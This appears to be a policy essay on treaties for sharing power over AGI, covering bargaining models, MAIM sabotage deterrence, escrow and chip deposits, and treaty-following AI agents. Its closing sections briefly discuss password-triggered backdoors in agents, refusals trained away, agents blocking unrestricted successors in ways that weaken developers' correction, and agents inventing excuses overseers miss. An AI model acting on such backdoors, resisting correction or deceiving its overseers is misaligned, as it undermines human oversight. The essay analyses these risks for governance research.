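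In its model, the winner of a race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser controls one. Each state values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If each state has an even chance of winning, a guaranteed 100 units is worth as much to it as racing. The two states need only 200 units between them to be as well off as if they raced, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to share. If *p* is the leading state's chance of winning, the surplus is 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

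| Leading state's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 80% | 16% | 84% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

Suppose the odds are even today, but a year from now one of the two states will have a 90% chance of winning. Neither knows which, but in either case the surplus will have fallen from 98% to 60%. Forethought shows that the expected surplus shrinks over time from any starting odds, so even a state that is already behind should not expect to get a better bargain by waiting.

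The leading state in this model would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92%, because winning everything is worth only 8% more to it than getting half. If winning everything were worth 50% more, the state would reject an even split once its chance passed 67%, leaving aside any risk of catastrophe. States that value dominance highly therefore have even less time to agree on equal terms.

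An early deal still has to hold once one party could profit from breaking it. A reader of Forethought's summary of the argument, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, replied that stronger parties have often broken earlier deals. Forethought is unsure whether states could enforce such an agreement, but is more hopeful than not.

States have the strongest reason to agree early on the division of power, because both sides gain from settling it before they know who will win. They have more reason to wait on subjects that people understand poorly, such as the rights of digital beings. A treaty could therefore guarantee each party's sovereignty and a minimum share of resources now, and leave most other matters to a later convention.

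### What applies if the parties cannot agree

The default, meaning what happens if the talks fail, matters a great deal because a party that likes it can refuse every proposal. The three main designs have different defaults.

| Design | When the parties decide | If they fail to agree | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | During a one-month pause at the threshold | The pause ends | The leading state |
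| Forethought's interim treaty | Within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner | Unstated, but the interim terms probably continue | Mainly the United States |
| Finke's halt | Within five years of the start | The halt ends unless the parties extend it by two years | A party that wants to race |

If MacAskill's convention failed, the United States could resume development after a month without breaking any promise. The other countries would have paused for nothing, though they could still carry out the threats that had led the United States to negotiate.

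### An interim treaty to replace by 2045

Forethought's draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI" defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If AGI arrived in 2030, the parties would have until 2035 to make definitive arrangements. If it arrived in 2042, or never, the deadline would be 2045. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft does not list choosing the committee's members as a major decision, so the United States could presumably choose them alone. However, the committee could not postpone the talks beyond 2045.

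The draft has no rule for what happens if the parties miss the deadline. Under Article XV of the original Intelsat agreement, the interim terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The parties aimed to have the new terms in force by 1970, but this took until 1973. The agreement, as published in the UK Treaty Series, also limited what the conference could decide. Whatever form the permanent arrangements took, they had to protect members' investments and let every party contribute to general policy.

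If the AGI project followed this example, the United States could keep control of ordinary decisions for as long as it rejected the alternatives. The other founders would keep their keys and their say over major decisions. They would probably still prefer this to letting the treaty lapse, because that would also end the ban on outside training, and most of the leading AI companies are American. Countries that wanted to join the founders on equal terms would have to keep waiting.

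The five years would also start only once AGI existed, whereas MacAskill wants states to negotiate before one country pulls far ahead. By then the parties would know much more, but some might have lost most of their bargaining power. Forethought raises this problem for fixed-term agreements in general. When such an agreement is renegotiated, the new terms will reflect whatever imbalance has developed, and parties that expect this may race for a stronger position before the deadline.

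### Finke's five-year halt

Finke would have states limit AI development immediately and decide later how to relax the limits. The proposal is based on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed mainly to research and adopted binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for states to wait that long for restrictions. The agreement would therefore start with a ceiling on training computation, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for raising it in stages.

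The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. They might require approval by a council of experts, solutions to a list of technical problems like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, or a capable model that well-paid testers cannot induce to produce harmful output. Finke does not recommend any particular condition and thinks none of these would be enough alone. He considers accuracy most important, by which he means that a condition should reflect the real level of risk even when companies work hard to satisfy it without reducing the danger.

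The parties themselves would have to accept the conditions, because an organisation with the final say might set conditions that were too strict or too lax. If the parties failed to agree after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. An extension would also require agreement, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and let the halt expire. The leading state would have the most to gain from this. AI companies would also know when the halt was due to expire, and Finke expects that interested groups might concentrate their lobbying on the decision to renew.

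He suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties might be enough to move to the next phase. This would stop a minor party from blocking the conditions, but the group would almost certainly include the United States and China, and either could still withhold its consent.

The drafters could reverse the default and keep the halt in force until the parties agreed on conditions. That would favour states that expected to lose a race, any of which could then block relaxation indefinitely. The leading state would be less willing to sign, and Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The leading state could still leave with four months' notice, but it would have to cite extraordinary events as justification. Under Finke's own default, it could wait for the halt to expire without giving a reason.

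## The view that threatened sabotage can back an agreement

MacAskill's convention would work only while other countries could still credibly threaten the leading state. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (co-founder of the data company Scale AI) expect states to renege on any treaty about superintelligence that has no threat of force behind it. They propose basing the whole arrangement on sabotage deterrence, in which each great power prevents a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the rival's project.

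They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But under MAIM a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), therefore compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

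### What would provoke the sabotage

The main trigger is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The first state to achieve this might turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals would have a reason to stop it whatever they thought of its intentions, because their survival would be in danger if it lost control of its system and they would be at its mercy if it didn't.

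A rival would start with covert interference. If the project continued, the rival would move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and as a last step it would threaten assets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the leading state a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the leading state would slow itself down in the race if it tried to protect its project from sabotage first. They note that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that many laboratories have poor security. A government considering a dash for dominance should therefore expect to fail, and would not try.

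Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff like this to develop whether or not anyone plans it, but they think governments could make it safer. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they urge the United States to tell rivals plainly which projects it would not tolerate. They also say states should build data centres far from cities, leave harmless AI projects alone and avoid hardening their own projects against sabotage. Avoiding such hardening would resemble the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that the two superpowers remained vulnerable to each other. Later, states could add inspections and switches that let them halt a project jointly.

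Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the standoff is, taking the United States as the leading state. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a purely American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would respond with enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. That is too low for a treaty to rely on by itself, but a treaty could raise the last two probabilities by making a breach easier to recognise and by offering the United States acceptable terms for backing down.

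### Adding the threat to a joint project

If the United States stayed in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", it would keep its 52% of the profits, while seizing the project would be an all-or-nothing gamble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gamble had an 80% chance of success. Seizure would then be worth 80% of the profits on average, compared with 52% for staying. Now suppose the other founders had a 50% chance of disabling the seized project before its lead became decisive. Seizure would be worth only 40%, and the United States would do better to stay. Staying would be the better choice whenever the chance of disabling the project was above 35%.

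The threat of sabotage depends on there being time between taking the project and being able to dominate everyone with it. In the earlier worked example, the agreement failed because the weaker state could foresee a steep fall in its chance of winning a war. If that state can disable its rival's project, it may prevent the fall without a full war, and the rival has a reason to keep giving it a share.

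Sharing the project also weakens one of the best objections to MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, argues that a state that halts its AI programme out of fear loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has wrecked, so it may see little reason to stop. In the calculation above, stopping would then be worth nothing, so even a 10% chance of success would justify carrying on. But if a member of a joint project decides against a seizure, it still has its share of a working project.

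A treaty would also provide clearer triggers for sabotage. If American officials locked the other founders' staff out of a data centre, those founders would know within hours, but they would find it much harder to tell when a private laboratory had handed the last of its research over to AI. Even with a treaty, they might miss a secret copy of the weights.

Lawful withdrawal is a harder case. If the other founders threatened sabotage as soon as a member gave notice, the right to leave would mean little, and a member that wanted to leave would have good reason to skip the notice and seize what it could. The founders could instead threaten to act only if the departing state trained models above the treaty's limit or began an intelligence recursion. The treaty would have to keep the limit binding on a state after it withdrew, which Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows.

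### Seeing the trigger in time

For the threat to work, the remaining parties must be able to detect the trigger in time to act and still have a working means of sabotage. The leading state must also believe that they will act if it breaks the agreement and leave it alone if it complies. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a similar checklist from deterrence theory and concludes that MAIM, as first proposed, is unlikely to be effective or stable.

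Wildeford's main objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that sabotage lacks a clear trigger. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one, a nuclear attack. AI's part in AI research grows gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Models can also gain abilities after training that their developers did not foresee, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

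Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state that needs inspectors to detect the activity that would trigger sabotage cannot make a convincing threat until the inspectors are there. Founders of a joint project would find this easier, since they would agree on inspections at the start and have their own people inside the project.

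Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns of two opposite mistakes. A government might count its rival's chips and data centres but miss a better algorithm, and do nothing. Or it might attack because its rival is stockpiling chips, when the chips are for an ordinary cloud computing service. If each side also fears that the other will strike on thin evidence, each has a reason to strike first. More spying could help, but an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal from it too, and the rival may not be able to tell which the agent is doing.

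In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

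A vague threat of sabotage is a good answer to the worry that the leading state will creep up to the line, since that state cannot know how close it can safely get. It does much less about false alarms, because it also leaves a state that is complying unsure whether it is safe. MIRI would prefer earlier and more visible triggers, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers. These would make monitoring easier but delay some of AI's benefits.

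### Whether sabotage would do enough

MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, because developers can restore an earlier copy of a model and repair their equipment. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the United States and China, they often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. MIRI reports no exercise in which even physical strikes halted AI development, though it admits that the sample is small.

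A delay would most help parties that could use it to catch up. If the United States left "Intelsat for AGI" and the eight remaining founders had the model's weights and half of the computing power, a six-month delay might be enough for them to catch up. For a country without its own project, the same delay would only postpone defeat. Sabotage therefore complements the shared keys and foreign data centres in Forethought's plan, but would be a poor replacement for them.

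Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking its rivals. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least have a warning.

A government might be unable or unwilling to carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that Washington might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, though a few small attacks could show that it was serious. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, adds that China may not want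 to attack. It might prefer to let the Americans finish first, then steal their research and put it to better use. Wrecking their laboratories would then be counterproductive.

The threat is least believable from the founders that Forethought has in mind, because they are all American allies. It is hard to imagine the Japanese government sabotaging data centres in Virginia over a breach of the project's voting rules. China and Russia could make the threat more convincingly, but neither would be a founder. They might still help deter a seizure, since a superintelligence under purely American control would probably alarm them more than one that nine governments had to agree to use. The smaller founders would then depend partly on states outside the treaty for their security, and those states might be just as willing to sabotage the joint project.

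### Leaving a compliant state alone

A threat to punish a breach deters the leading state only if it expects to be safe while it complies. In the example, staying in the treaty was worth 52 to the United States and seizure was worth 40. If the United States thought there was more than a 23% chance that someone would wreck its part of the project even while it complied, staying would be worth less than 40, and the threat of sabotage would become a reason to leave.

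False alarms are one source of that risk, and extortion is another. A party that can disable the project could threaten to do so unless it got a larger share. MIRI also discusses a state that cannot see the trigger and threatens unrelated assets to force its rival to accept inspections. MIRI expects rivals to resist this as blackmail.

Small members would have the least to lose by making such a threat. The eight founders other than the United States would have an average of just under 2% of the equity each. If one of them had a 50% chance of permanently disabling the project, its expected loss from carrying out the threat would average about one percentage point of equity, plus whatever punishment followed. The United States' expected loss would be 26 points, so it might pay a good deal to avoid the attack if it thought one payment would be enough. Giving each small member a larger stake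 would make its threats less believable.

An extortionist normally has to identify itself to collect, so the United States could retaliate, but a member that only wanted to slow the Americans down could stay anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja think anonymity doesn't harm MAIM, because fear of sabotage can deter a state that doesn't know who would carry it out. But a leading state that is keeping its promises needs to know who attacked it before it can punish them, and Mueller warns that covert attacks weaken any threat of retaliation.

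Delaney mentions that the United States could publicly commit to severe retaliation against sabotage. This would discourage extortion, but also discourage the other founders from acting after a real breach. The United States could limit the commitment to attacks on a project that was complying with the treaty. Somebody would then have to decide whether the project was complying, and a careful investigation might use up the time the others needed to act. Requiring several founders to agree before any of them acted would be quicker than an investigation, and would protect the United States from a single greedy member, though not from a group.

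Extortion is also riskier for a state that is itself racing to develop AI. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American AI while expanding its own, and to be more willing to negotiate if China accepts limits too. A state that wants its threats to support an agreement would therefore have to restrain its own AI development.

### A threat that expires

Mazarr points out that if one side reaches superintelligence before its rival attempts sabotage, it will be able to block the attempt. Ordinary security improvements could weaken the threat well before then. Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of working when the founders sign the treaty, and better defences reduce this chance by a fifth each year. The other numbers are the same as before.

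| Years after signing | Chance that sabotage works | Value of seizure | Value of staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40 | 52 | Stay |
| 1 | 40% | 48 | 52 | Stay |
| 2 | 32% | 54 | 52 | Seize |
| 5 | 16% | 67 | 52 | Seize |

The threat of sabotage would protect the agreement for less than two years. The other founders could foresee this and might be tempted to sabotage the American part of the project in the first year, while they still could, even if the United States had done nothing wrong. This is the commitment problem again, with sabotage in place of war. If the United States foresaw that temptation, it would have less reason to trust that compliance would keep it safe.

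The milder forms of sabotage would probably stop working first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. Fearon's argument that AGI will not end nuclear vulnerability suggests the most extreme threats could last much longer. But few governments would believe that another government would risk nuclear war over its voting rights in an AI project.

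The parties could try to preserve the threat of sabotage by restricting defences, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. But missile defences need large radars and launchers, whereas a laboratory can improve its computer security without outsiders noticing. The restriction would also have a serious drawback, because a project that governments can sabotage is likely to be open to thieves. Forethought's founders would want the best security they could get for the model's weights.

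Some analysts at RAND would instead protect AI projects from sabotage. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States disperses and hardens its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, also recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. These measures could reduce the risk of war in the next few years, but they would also take away the weaker parties' means of enforcing a power-sharing agreement. Mazarr thinks the weaker parties would lose little, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving any state absolute dominance. They would have less need of sabotage if he is right, but if he is wrong, they would have given it up just when they needed it.

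### Replacing the threat before it fails

MAIM's supporters do not expect it to last. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to a more verifiable system, and they describe it as scaffolding for enforceable agreements. The remaining parties should therefore use those years to get safeguards installed that will keep working after their threats stop being effective.

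*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, argues that governments may recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, so they should develop AI together under shared oversight instead of waiting for a trigger. A more detailed design from 2026 combines a shared institution with sabotage deterrence. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier chips at a few remote sites, and votes from about 30% of its members would be enough to switch them off. If someone captured the organisation or disabled the switches, individual states could still attack the sites as a last resort.

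With nine members, three could stop the project, whereas the scheme of signed messages described earlier required six. The lower number would make it harder for the United States to protect a seized project by winning over a few allies. It would also make extortion easier, because a discontented government would need only two partners. The last resort would be credible only while the sites were open to attack, so it would expire like any other threat of sabotage.

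The switches would also take time to build, and the leading state would have to let others install them on its territory. It would gain by stalling, since each month of delay would weaken the threat that had led it to negotiate. A treaty could set a deadline for each stage of the work and bar the project from training a more capable model until the previous stage was complete. If the leading state missed a deadline and kept training, the others would have to decide whether to begin sabotage over a construction delay. The leading state would know that they would find this harder to justify than sabotage in response to an open seizure.

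## The view that a leading state can tie its own hands

A leading state that stalled on installing the switches would keep its rivals frightened, and they might attack. It therefore has its own reason to make its promises believable. Patell and Guest, who ask how the United States could reassure its rivals, call this strategy "restraint". They think it could serve America's interests, because even a preventive war that the United States won would probably do the country great harm.

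They examine two approaches, costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal imposes a cost on the state that either reveals its intentions or changes what it will later want to do. A foreclosure guarantee would leave the state unable to subjugate others even if it later wanted to. The United States could adopt either without a treaty, but a treaty could require them and set how long they last.

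### Four kinds of costly signal

An aggressive government can promise restraint as easily as a peaceful one, so rivals have little reason to believe a promise that involves no loss for the state making it. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Quek, who sorts such losses by when a state incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct.

| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct |
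|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise |
| Sunk costs | Now | None |
| Installment costs | Later | None |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps its promise |

A public promise ties a government's hands if voters or allies would punish it for breaking it. Quek's other examples are ways to show a willingness to fight. Building a military base in an ally's country is a sunk cost, and running the base is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they lower a state's losses if it goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse this last idea, so that a state would recover its money by staying peaceful.

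### Why an aggressive state would pay too

The paper's appendices model the problem as a game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. A restrained state would gain nothing by subjugating its rival. The leading state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

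Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 20 in a preventive war and that dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the same loss and also get its chance at dominance. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the spending. The spending also doesn't change what the state does afterwards, since the money is gone whether or not it attacks.

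Installment costs fail for the same reason. The state owes the payments either way, and a state that dominated everyone could presumably stop paying. Patell and Guest see one modest use for sunk costs, in strengthening a public promise. Voters might be angrier about a broken promise if their government had also wasted money on it.

A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise can make the promise credible. If the penalty is at least 100, even the aggressive government does better to keep its word. Both kinds of government then make the same promise and keep it, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. The rival never finds out which kind it faces, but it can rely on the promise either way.

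Patell and Guest also find a case in which a signal would reveal the aggressive government. If that government thinks leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as a preventive war, perhaps because rivals might catch up, it would refuse to make the promise when the penalty is 120 or more. The rival would then know the government was aggressive and, in the model, would attack. A penalty that makes both kinds of government behave is therefore better for keeping the peace than one that reveals which kind the rival faces.

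### Placing assets in escrow

Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. Patell and Guest therefore consider escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the leading state would forfeit if it broke its promise.

Let *G* be what the state would gain by breaking the promise, *E* the value of the deposit and *q* the chance that the state would lose the deposit if it broke the promise. The state does at least as well by keeping the promise when *q* × *E* is at least *G*. If the gain is 100 and the chance of losing the deposit is 50%, the deposit has to be at least 200. The table shows how the required deposit changes if AI makes dominance ten times as valuable, or if the state has an 80% chance of recapturing its deposit.

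| Situation | Gain from breaking the promise | Chance of forfeiture | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| AI multiplies the gain by ten | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| The state can often recapture the deposit | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |

If the deposit stayed at 200, the state in the last row would risk an average loss of 20 for a gain of 1,000, which is the power shift problem again. Patell and Guest suggest the deposit could grow with the American economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. Americans would hate to lose the original Declaration of Independence, but a government determined to dominate the world would probably accept the loss.

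The custodian might also confiscate the deposit by mistake. If a state that kept its promise had a 10% chance of losing its deposit this way, the first deposit in the table would have to rise from 200 to 250, and the state's expected loss would be 25. In Patell and Guest's model, the state loses its deposit even if its rival attacks first. Negotiators would presumably change that term, because no government would want to lose its deposit for responding to an attack.

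The parties would also have to decide when the state gets its assets back. If the custodian returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then and break its promise. The custodian could instead keep them for some years after the state's AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up in relative safety.

### Keeping chips abroad

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is for the United States to deposit a significant number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. Its companies would use the chips remotely without ever getting them back. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. MIRI's notes mention a similar arrangement, mainly to stop a state from leaving a halt treaty with its chips.

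Such a deposit would gain value as AI became more useful, so it might keep up with the gain from breaking the promise better than a deposit of money would. It would lose value if the United States used its AI to design better chips and built them at home. The treaty would therefore need to set the share of American computing power that had to stay abroad, not just a number of chips.

A dominant state might still take the chips by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on a rival, so the United States would have to strike both at once. This is harder than striking the rival alone, but a state with a decisive advantage might manage it.

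The leading state could escape its commitment more easily by withdrawing lawfully. If the host had to return the chips when the notice period ended, the leading state could withdraw, take them back and then dominate the others without breaching the treaty. To prevent this, the treaty would have to allow the host to keep the chips for some years after the leading state withdraws, and to destroy them if there is an attack during that time.

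### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest also propose more ordinary measures. They expect each to be too weak alone but hope that several together might reassure a rival. Diplomats could regularly repeat American assurances, which would give rivals some evidence that the government's aims had not changed. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty. Developers could write that respect into the documents that specify how their models should behave, and the government could publish the rules for changing those documents.

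Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Recent presidents have ordered air strikes without its approval, in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. Koh, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, presented the administration's legal case for the Libya strikes to Congress. American governments have argued that some operations are not "hostilities", which must end within 60 days unless Congress approves them.

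A new law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert action is even harder for Congress to control, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

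These measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special safeguards for AI-derived weapons, rivals might conclude that it was about to have some.

### Foreclosure guarantees

A foreclosure guarantee would stop the United States from subjugating a rival even if it no longer cared about penalties. Developers could keep certain abilities, such as designing radically new weapons, out of American AI systems, or train the systems to refuse to use those abilities even when the government asked. A rival that fully believed the guarantee would not have to fear being subjugated after a change of government in Washington.

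Patell and Guest see serious obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. A rival would need to confirm that every American system it knew about had the limits and that no secret system lacked them. The second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

Useful research can also produce weapons. An AI system that refused every military task might still discover a material or an energy source that the armed forces could use without its help. Forbidding all such research would mean losing many of AI's benefits.

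The guarantee would also have to hold for the next generation of AI, since a restricted system might help to build a successor without the restrictions. In principle, each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same limits. But this would be extremely hard to achieve, and it would deliberately weaken developers' ability to correct a system that had turned out badly. The same technique could also keep bad principles in place indefinitely.

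A weaker state might reject even a perfect guarantee of this kind. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a sovereignty guarantee, in which a state promises that its AI will not threaten others' security, from a balance-of-power guarantee, which stops it from getting too far ahead. Leading states would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because they could keep their lead. But such a guarantee might cover only the dangers that negotiators could foresee, such as better missile defences. By the time an unforeseen danger appeared, the weaker state would be far behind and poorly placed to demand new terms. It might do better to insist on a balance of power while it still had some leverage.

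### Weapons that limit their owner

Patell and Guest also consider two mechanisms they describe as speculative. "Active shields", an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but those locks restrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire.

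Rivals would have to confirm that the United States could not remove the limits from its shields, and that the shields made up a large enough part of its arsenal. The shields would also have to detect attacks reliably, because the United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and a rival might conceal a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would have an incentive to propose unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

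A geographical limit would be simpler, because the weapon would only need to detect its location. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. But it then could not retaliate against that rival, so a nuclear power would be unlikely to accept such a limit on its main deterrent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that secure chips could restrict drones to defensive missions. They warn that if the chips only let others check how the drones were configured, the owner could end the checks at any time. Chips that enforced the limits themselves would give a stronger guarantee.

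The other mechanism, automatic degradation, would punish a first strike without anyone having to decide to do so. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Under that resolution, if one participant complained, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

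An emergency override would protect the United States from a false alarm, but a dominant United States could also use it to escape punishment. Without an override, a rival might forge evidence of a first strike to shut down American defences just before attacking. The United States could also build new systems outside the arrangement. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such deep limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should.

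### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Writing sovereignty into a model's instructions resembles a broader proposal in Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI*. The paper starts from a problem that AI agents could create even for a government that means to keep its word. A loyal agent with no regard for the law might breach a treaty, without being told to, to help its government. Other states could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal instructions or leak them to the press, but such an agent would be less likely to do either.

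The proposed agents would obey their government unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would write out its reasoning, identify the relevant clauses and compare plausible interpretations. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was higher than the parties had agreed to accept.

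An agent of this kind would treat the treaty as a limit on what it may do. It would not need to fear punishment or care about its state's reputation, which Finke expects to be the main reason great powers comply. The proposal is therefore attractive for restraining a state too powerful for any penalty to deter, provided that the agents work and the state cannot quickly replace them.

There is some evidence that AI can do the legal work. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international-law contest for students. The judges scored the briefs average to superior but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In another test, the scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but had not used it to reach their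 answers. *Mind The Gap* (2026) likewise identifies a technical gap in the assumption that an agent can "reflect" on a legal question and decide to refuse.

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that governments might not need to know how an agent reasons if they can test it on enough cases to be satisfied with its answers. Today's models would probably do better on the 2025 tests. But a more skilled agent could invent more convincing excuses for its government, and the people overseeing it might not spot them.

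The larger difficulty is that a government may not want its agents to refuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a state could train an agent to ignore the treaty whenever someone entered a secret password, or retrain it after inspectors had approved it. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check for such tricks, but they would need extensive access. The paper also notes that treaties change, so it is harder to train an agent to obey one than to follow a fixed rule, such as a ban on making biological weapons. It estimates that the method might become feasible in "1–100? years".

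### When the agent's state lawfully withdraws

Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how such a treaty should deal with withdrawal. They say that agents could cope with reservations and partial amendments as long as each knew which version of the treaty applied to its state. If the same approach governed withdrawal, the agents would stop refusing on the day their state ceased to be a party. For example, if the leading state in the five-state case gave four months' notice in March, its agents would still refuse to help shut out the common board in June but would help in July.

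The agents would still be useful during the notice period, because they should go on refusing if their government tried to leave early. A government might show them a forged record of withdrawal, so they would need a trustworthy source, such as an authenticated public register. Some withdrawals would also be disputed, as North Korea's from the NPT still is. In such a dispute, the leading state's agents might accept that state's view of the law unless the treaty required them to wait for a tribunal's ruling.

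Drafters could make the agents more useful by stating which duties survive withdrawal, as Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows. After a state withdraws, for example, the agents might stop enforcing its duty to share profits but for another ten years refuse to attack its former partners.

Someone would then need authority to change the agents. If the departing state could retrain them on its own, the surviving duties would last only until it did. If every change required the remaining parties' consent, foreign governments would have a lasting say over software that might run the state's army and ministries, and could block urgent repairs. Few governments would sign a treaty on those terms. A compromise would let the state change anything except the surviving duties, which only the parties acting together could alter before those duties expired. Maas and Olasunkanmi raise the possibility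 of locking certified models against changes. Splitting the keys among several governments could help enforce that.

None of this would stop the state from building new agents that had never followed the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether agents that do AI research could ensure that their successors also comply. They worry that governments would refuse to give agents the access and authority this would require, and that doing so would be dangerous if an agent had flawed aims. Treaty-following agents would therefore delay a determined state for as long as it took to replace them. The delay would be most valuable if other governments could see the replacement happening.

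### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Their strongest argument is that a real rival would be unsure of both, so the measures only need to make subjugation seem unlikely enough that the rival does not attack.

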